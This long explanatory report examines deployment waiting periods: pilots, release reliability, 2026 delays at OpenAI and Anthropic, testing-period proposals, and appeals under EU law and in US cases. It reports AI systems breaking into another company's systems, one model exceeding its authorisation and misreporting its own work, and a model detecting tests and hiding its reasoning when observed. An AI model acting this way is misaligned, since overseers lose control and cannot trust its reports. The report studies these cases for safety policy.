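Public bodies may need the waiting time for work beyond the model itself. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health check. The other analyses children's reading aloud for signs of early learning difficulties. Both were technically promising, but neither had gone beyond a limited pilot.

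The team behind the photograph tool collected its first data and began developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months, because each school had to agree to give access and the school calendar limited when the team could collect data. The tool had been used in about a dozen schools, and the wider rollout still depended partly on whether there were staff schools could refer children to.

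For the reading tool, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, formal referral routes and measures against stigma. These changes might not make the model more accurate, but if a school flags a child and has nobody to help, the child may get a damaging label and no benefit. Legara and colleagues don't measure what children lost during the wait or what harm it prevented, so the two cases show why such tools get held back but not whether the delay was worth it.

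### Trying a system before committing to it

A pilot can also teach an organisation how to use a system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, wait a year, or run a small pilot and decide afterwards. In the model, a pilot earns nothing directly, but it improves the company's ability to use whatever technology comes next.

Suppose a system costs $1.5 million and brings in $1 million this year. Next year's technology is equally likely to be no better or three times as useful, and the installed system captures a fifth of any improvement. Ignoring interest, the three choices have these expected values:

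| Choice | Calculation, in $ million | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | 1 − 1.5 + 1 + 0.2 | $0.70 million |
| Wait, then install only if the technology has improved | 0.5 × (3 − 1.5) | $0.75 million |
| Spend $0.2 million on a pilot that raises the benefit of next year's system by half | 0.5 × (4.5 − 1.5) − 0.2 | $1.30 million |

Faster progress can make waiting more attractive. If next year's technology were either twice or four times as useful as today's, the value of waiting would rise by $0.75 million and the value of installing now by only $0.2 million. Greater uncertainty also favours waiting, because the company can decline to invest if the technology disappoints. But if the installed system could capture all the improvement, installing now would be worth $1.5 million, more than the pilot.

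A new version of a model the company already runs is close to that last case, since it usually fits into the existing system. Tewari's argument therefore applies more to large, hard-to-reverse purchases than to routine updates. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the argument is purely theoretical and leaves out competition and the chance that a system harms people.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Acemoglu and Lensman that includes possible disasters. According to that summary, gradual adoption is best while a technology's dangers are uncertain, because each period without an accident makes one seem less likely. Adoption can then speed up, but it should start more slowly if the possible damage is large.

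The same reasoning applies to a single update. If a version has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent after 30,000 cases with no sign of the fault. Those cases provide almost no evidence about a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Do faster releases fail more often?

There is more data on this question for ordinary software than for retrained models. A software bug often causes a visible failure, while a faulty model may just be wrong a little more often. But both kinds of release rely on tests, approval and rollback, and both come under pressure when changes arrive faster.

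DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys software teams every year. Its early work suggested that small, frequent deployments were more reliable than large, rare ones. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which covers nearly 5,000 people, teams that used AI more tended to deliver more changes, a reversal of the previous year's result. They also had more instability, which DORA measures by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes after an incident. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) attributes the instability to making more changes without strong automated tests, version control and fast feedback. These are survey results, so they can't show that the extra speed caused the failures.

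The survey linked good internal platforms, the shared tools that teams use to build and release software, to both more instability and better overall performance. In a correction to the report, DORA suggests that teams take more risks when a platform makes recovery fast and easy. The extra risk makes sense for a web page that engineers can restore in minutes, but it is harder to justify at a benefits agency, where a rollback can't undo the weeks a claimant spent without money.

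Even a small rise in failures can be expensive. In a sample calculation from DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, the share of failed changes rises from 5 to 6 per cent, and the extra downtime costs $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). An organisation might well miss such a rise, because it would need about 8,100 releases before the rise and another 8,100 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At ten releases a day, each set would take more than two years.

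The most detailed evidence from a single company is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests (proposed code changes) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

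Human review declined, however. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The stable reversal rate may mean that automated review made up for the decline in human review, or that reversals are a poor measure of faults. He and colleagues point out that some defects and incidents don't lead to reversals, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The firm gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its results may be better than average.

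The software company Faros AI reported a much worse trend. In its two years of data on about 22,000 developers, the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled, according to Entrepreneur. Changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because engineers can resolve an incident with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and He and colleagues' count of reversals would miss that incident. But Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, and its figures don't show how much of the increase came from faster releases.

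Slow deployment can also prolong harm by delaying a fix. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Organisations in the survey took an average of 18.4 days to deploy a fix after finding a security problem in their code, and 39 per cent said that pressure to release quickly got in the way of fixing problems before deployment. Both findings can be true, because a team can rush new features and still be slow to fix problems. Organisations can reduce such delays by having a faster approval route for rollbacks and small fixes than for new versions. OpenAI did something similar when it changed ChatGPT's instructions on the Sunday night and left the slower rollback for Monday.

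## How long should AI companies wait before using or releasing a new model?

A payments company only has to decide how long to review a new model before the model handles customers' cases. A company that builds large AI models can delay at three points: before training the next model, before letting its own staff use a finished model, and before giving the public a model that staff already use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, delayed at all three points between them, and people inside and outside the industry disagreed about how long each delay should last.

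### Why use inside the company matters

Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, sometimes months before customers get them. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's internal code. OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

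A fault in such a model can affect its successors. For example, a model that altered a few experimental results could lead researchers to train the next version badly. A safety test just before public release would come too late to prevent this. Partly for this reason, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls for checks throughout development. METR also points out that someone could steal a model before anyone uses it.

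Internal use also speeds up development. METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. It also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI could build better AI without human help, each model might shorten the time to the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. A wait before internal use is mainly an attempt to slow this process.

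### Testing time before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report: GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers of the newer o3 got only days. People involved said that tests were less thorough and that resources were too limited. A former employee criticised the company for testing intermediate versions instead of the finished model.

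OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published records partly support this account. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and outside testers have disclosed, using Claude for the research and then spot-checking it.

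| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
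| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

At least one outside tester therefore had more than a few days to test o3. But every period in the table is shorter than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most tests under the European Union's code of practice for such models. Developers often don't disclose how long testers had, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

Heidecke's point about automation holds best for tests that already exist. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken a significant amount of time to develop, and faster computers would not have shortened that time much.

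### The delays of 2026

Long delays predate 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2026, delays became more frequent and affected more stages.

Some delays affected only the public. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI expected this stage to last a couple of weeks and objected to making it the normal procedure.

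In July, OpenAI models under test, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence. The company said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

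In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off involved. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models, but a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask for permission. Waiting resolves that trade-off only if the company uses the time to change the model. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models the week before it made that decision.

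By November, OpenAI had set out three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. The wait depends on the evidence, so a model could pass quickly or never.

Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, though safety and security work could start at once. It had also delayed full internal use of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Business Standard's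 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It had released updated models earlier that month.

Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. This is one of five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which accompanied the announcement. Another would block the training or use of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

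### A fixed testing period

annawang (2026) made a more detailed proposal for the second wait in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on 11 November on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The wait would begin when a developer files a model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use matches the hash on file.

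For the next *X* days, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. A legislature would set *X*, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90 as faults become harder to find quickly. A fault that involves memory, long tasks or many agents working together might not show up in 10 days.

The rule would apply once any version of a model exceeds a minimum level of capability and is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early for one specific purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the permission.

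Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the pause and might cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumed.

The proposal would not be easy to enforce in full. A hash makes it easy to show which model existed on a given day, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the model well or that staff used it only for safety work. The developer would also be the first to judge whether a model is capable enough to fall under the rule, and annawang doesn't say what the penalty for a wrong judgement would be.

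The waiting period also complicates repairs, because changing any parameter changes the hash and restarts the wait. Suppose *X* is 60 and the developer finds a moderate fault on day 50. It could start using the faulty model in 10 days or a repaired one in 60, which is a strong reason to leave the fault alone. The law could carry the elapsed time over to sufficiently similar versions, but somebody would have to decide which versions qualify.

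A fixed wait also doesn't stop the flow of new models. If a developer filed a new version every 10 days and each had to wait 60 days, one would clear every 10 days after the first 60. Its staff would always be working with a model about two months old.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Because research continues with the previous model, a 60-day wait delays a developer's progress by less than 60 days for each new model. Suppose the new model would make research 20 per cent faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do the work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would lose just over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days with the 60-day wait and 7 with the 14-day wait.

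These losses add up over successive models, and a late model also delays the ones after it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total with a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

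In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The simulation suggests that gaining even one extra year would require a wait of about six months or longer, because each further day of waiting seems to add slightly less delay than the one before. The AI Futures Project has itself floated a rule that would allow only models at least nine months old to assist AI research. The waiting period is only one part of Amodei's plan, though, and the limits on capability could cause much longer delays.

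Gould and Bostock's figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much each model speeds up research. METR's estimate of a doubling in a year is closer to a measurement of that effect, but it covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Nobody has yet compared a developer's progress with and without a waiting period.

There is even less evidence about safety. Anthropic says that delaying its training helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a real benefit if many of them were serious, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the fixes prevented, and Anthropic might have found some of the issues without a delay. OpenAI says its new reviews give it more confidence in its models, but that is a judgement rather than a measured fall in incidents.

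### Would testers use the time well?

The case for longer waits is that safety work takes time and that more time would now be useful. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. Today's models do show such faults, and researchers can study them before more capable models arrive. If each generation also takes less time to build, a testing period of fixed length will take up a growing share of the time a model is in use, but testers will fall further behind if the period shrinks with the development cycle.

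More days of testing don't help if the tests no longer work. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

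Repeating those tests for another 60 days would have produced more of the same uncertain results. Spending those 60 days building better tests might have helped, and so might a rule withholding the model until testers had an answer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes the related criticism that mandatory testing may have no consequences, and that the major developers already test their models.

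### Release early or hold back?

A long wait before release delays the discovery of some faults, because they appear only when many people use a model for real work. One example is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says dangerous abilities may also stay hidden until a system is used in real, complex situations.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that if a developer delays only the public release, its staff keep using the model to build a stronger one, which widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see. Outside researchers, governments and the public then have less time to understand and respond to each model. Power also becomes more concentrated, because only a few people have the best AI. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February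 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. The essay tentatively concludes that an earlier release would have been better.

The recommendation is that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Ideally, they would release models that can do nearly all AI research to the public before using them internally for that research, which reverses the usual order.

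Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that investment and development should continue at full speed and only the release should wait, just as a new drug stays in the laboratory until it has passed safety trials. The comparison fits harm to customers better than harm during development, because an unreleased AI model, unlike an experimental drug, can help to design the next one.

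But an early public release gives criminals as well as researchers access to the model, and rival developers can use it to speed up their own work. AI Futures Notes accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and regards faster research by rivals as perhaps the biggest drawback of early release. A limited release to selected partners, as with GPT-5.6, gives fewer people the chance to misuse the model, but the developer also learns less about how the wider public would use it.

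How to weigh these points depends largely on the danger the model poses. A delay is easier to justify if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because one malicious user may be enough to cause the harm. Holding back the public release does almost nothing if the main danger is that the model might corrupt its successors.

### Rivals and benefits

While one company holds back a model, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better one. Rodriguez argues that this is why no developer wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced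 AI capabilities*.

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. A six-week delay is substantial by that measure. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

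AI companies could agree to observe the same waiting period, but competitors who jointly slow their products may break American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A waiting period required by law would avoid this problem and bind all domestic competitors equally.

A 60-day wait in the US would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. If the wait slowed American developers by four months, as in Gould and Bostock's simulation, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the US would lose more than half of that lead.

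ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could keep up their pace if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help, they would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind, mainly because they have far less computing power. Delaying public releases would leave them without new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same or even widen. Slower American development would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on little evidence about how much Chinese developers gain from American models, and they would change if China obtained many more chips.

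Waiting also withholds benefits. OpenAI objected that limited access to GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress could also delay new cures and other large gains.

Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models and find many new uses for them even if companies stopped building stronger ones. That is a good answer to the complaint about a delay in training, but a weaker one when the company has a finished model that people could be using now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its downsides. They would prepare for one now, and if automated research passed a danger threshold, they would move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to wider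 use of existing AI.

Others think a waiting period is far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Who checks the calendar?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's delay happened as the company describes it. The public never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because the company decides which research counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and which counts as safety research, which does not. Much of the work could plausibly count as either. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes could make the next model both safer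 and more capable.

The claim of a delay has some support. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that a delay took place.

Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its commitments. METR's work at Anthropic was a step towards this. In November OpenAI signed agreements that will give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access that includes unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

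This is more access than outsiders had before, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it is less than employees have. Apollo's six-person team has four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

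In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can restrain it at all. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it, and regulators can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without such backing may also hope for a much better-paid job at the company they are checking.

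A law could give evaluators that backing, and they would know from a dated hash when each wait began. To check whether staff kept to the 14 days, they would also need the company's records of which computing jobs used the new model and what each job was for.

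## Do appeals by affected people correct a system's errors?

The people a model affects each see only one decision, but they often know things about it that outside evaluators, who examine the model as a whole, could not. The shift worker whose benefit has stopped knows whether her nine employers are real. For an appeal to correct the decision, she must first learn that it was made and that a system played a part in it. She then needs the reasons for it and evidence that bears on them. Someone with the power to change the decision must consider that evidence, and the correction must arrive while it is still useful.

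Losses at these five points compound. If each point stops a fifth of the people with a good case who reach it, only about a third of all those with a good case get a remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Many appeals fail early on. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute on American states that did not tell people about an automated decision, explained it inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. People can sue over such failures, but many don't because of the cost or the time, or because they don't know their rights. Private companies have done no better. In a survey of 519 social media users that the paper describes, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those 230 found no instructions for appealing, and some never got an answer.

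### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Organisations often give people who want to appeal an explanation of the model's output as their main help. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations are too weak to support an appeal.

Suppose the agency tells the shift worker that it would have paid her if she had had eight employers instead of nine. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a very similar case with a different outcome. She may reply that eight and nine employers are practically the same, so the agency should treat both cases alike. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and perhaps the agency should have flagged the person with eight employers too.

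Another common method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case and estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the result. If LIME indicated that a longer record of honest claims raised her estimated risk, that would prove only that the model's estimate is wrong for some case close to hers, possibly by too little to change any decision. Nearly every model has such errors, so the agency could admit the error and still refuse to pay her.

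Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong. For example, a payroll database may have counted three of the woman's employers twice, recording nine when she has six. If the model passes her once the agency enters the right number, the agency can defend its original decision only by doubting the model. To find such errors, she needs to see the data held on her and to try a limited number of alternative values on the model, which the paper calls what-if access.

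She may also have relevant facts that the model doesn't use, such as the app's record of every shift she worked. The flag may have been reasonable given the model's inputs, but not once these records are taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible both with and without it. For a simple count of errors, this is guaranteed only when the threshold for flagging is 50 per cent. The agency's threshold of 20 per cent implies that a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrong flag, and with that threshold extra evidence can increase the number of wrong flags while reducing the total harm. A greater difficulty in practice is that no model exists for evidence nobody anticipated, so she has to persuade a person.

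The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, called predictive multiplicity. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the agency trains 100 versions that differ only in such choices and are about equally accurate, and 70 of them flag her claim while 30 pass it. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her by the agency's own standard, so a version picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

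That is a good reason for a caseworker to look at her claim, but it doesn't seem enough on its own to reverse the decision, because it doesn't show which group of models is right. Agreement between the models proves even less, because all 100 learned from the same records. If those records predate the shift-work apps, all 100 may wrongly flag her.

### Disputes over the standard itself

She can use any of these three kinds of evidence to challenge the agency under its own standard, which is to stop payments only if the risk of fraud is above 20 per cent. She could instead dispute the standard. About four in five claimants just above that threshold are honest, and she may think it wrong to leave so many honest people without money. Or she might object that a feature discriminates against a group, even though it helps to predict fraud.

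Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such objections but focus on arguments based on the agency's own standard. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and an organisation finds it hard to reject an argument from its own principles. Such arguments work best when both sides want the right answer. An insurer that saves money on every denial may not want it, and the paper leaves open who should supply the evidence and mediate in such cases.

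The distinction also affects who can hear the appeal. A caseworker can correct the number of employers, but somebody with authority over the agency's rules, such as a court, a minister or a legislature, has to decide whether 20 per cent is a fair threshold.

### Legal rights in late 2026

The right to contest comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if the person consents, a contract with the person requires it or another law authorises it. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more often rely on an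 authorising law, which must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on each output. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score. The case was about credit, but by the same reasoning, when a benefits model automatically stops a payment, that might itself be an automated decision even though a caseworker reviews the claim later.

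In a second ruling, in February 2025, the Court held that a woman who had been refused a phone contract had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her. An algorithm had judged her financially unreliable, and the company would not explain the result, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, emphasises that the explanation has to be detailed enough for people to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

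How much detail that requires is still debated. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to what-if access and to know how much equally good models disagree about them. But the Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Freiesleben and colleagues find too weak.

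The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the change could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts, but the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it in its first compromise draft. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The existing Article 22 still applies, because talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

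Another part of the package could make evidence harder to get. Under the Council's position, an organisation could treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of many near-identical requests sent only to cause harm. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory, since people often can't know what an organisation holds on them until they see it. The shift worker might have to make such a request if she suspected a mistake but had never seen the payroll data.

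The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the country's version of the GDPR to allow solely automated decisions in more cases, but it keeps people's rights to human intervention and to contest those decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, so it probably covers the benefits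 agency's model.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, not to a new decision. BEUC proposes that people first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. That authority could take action over the system, but the claimant would still need an ordinary appeal to get her money. Article 86 also covers only high-risk systems and does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that these limits may reduce its practical effect.

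Some organisations may also be unable to give a good explanation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's language model. The software firm may lack technical information about that model, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the software and for a rejected applicant to find out what happened.

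It is uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain until they apply. A claimant could answer that the list already exists and that lawmakers did not postpone the right to an explanation. The claimant's reading seems more natural, but a court may have to decide.

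### What an overturn rate measures

Private Medicare Advantage plans insure more than half of the people on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The plans often require approval before treatment. In 2023 they wholly or partly denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for approval, according to an analysis of federal data by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the plans wholly or partly overturned 81.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The shares were similar in 2024. The data do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that did not.

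It is tempting to conclude that about 80 per cent of all denials are wrong, or that the 88 per cent without an appeal are right. The figures support neither conclusion. Take 100,000 denials, of which people appeal 10 per cent and reviewers overturn 80 per cent of those. If the reviewers are always right, 8,000 denials were certainly wrong. The 90,000 that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong, so the total number of errors is anywhere from 8,000 to 98,000. If *a* is the share appealed and *v* the share of those overturned, the error rate lies between

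*av* and *av* + (1 − *a*)

With so few appeals, the second term makes the range almost useless. The lower limit is also uncertain, because some overturned denials were reasonable at the time, for example when a doctor sent a missing test result only with the appeal.

Checking a small random sample of the denials that nobody appealed narrows the range. If auditors check 400 of the 90,000 and find 40 wrong, the error rate among all 90,000 is about 10 per cent, give or take 3 points. Adding the successful appeals gives a total of roughly 17,000 errors, with a range of 14 to 20 per cent of all denials.

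The inspector general of the US health department similarly reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019, drawn from 15 of the largest insurers, and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that share also held in 2023 and every successful appeal corrected an error, only about 4 per cent of the denials without an appeal would have been wrong, compared with 82 per cent of those with one. The years and definitions differ, so the 4 per cent figure is not an estimate, but it illustrates how unrepresentative appeals can be. People with a strong case, or a doctor willing to argue it, are more likely to appeal.

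If even 13 per cent of the 3.2 million denials were wrong, that would be over 400,000 requests in a year. A plan can take up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal made before treatment, but it must decide an urgent one within 72 hours.

### Michigan: few people knew there was anything to appeal

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could find people guilty of benefit fraud without any human decision. When a worker's records disagreed with an employer's, the system sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker had stopped checking after finding a job. A worker who did not reply within ten days could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount. Workers had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

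When the state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own, it found about 85 per cent of them wrong. The error rate was lower, at about 44 per cent, among some 22,000 further findings in which staff had played some part. A count of appeals would have made the system look accurate despite these errors.

The automatic findings ended in August 2015, after 22 months. The state repaid about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The payments came years after some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

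### Australia: appeals succeeded and the scheme went on

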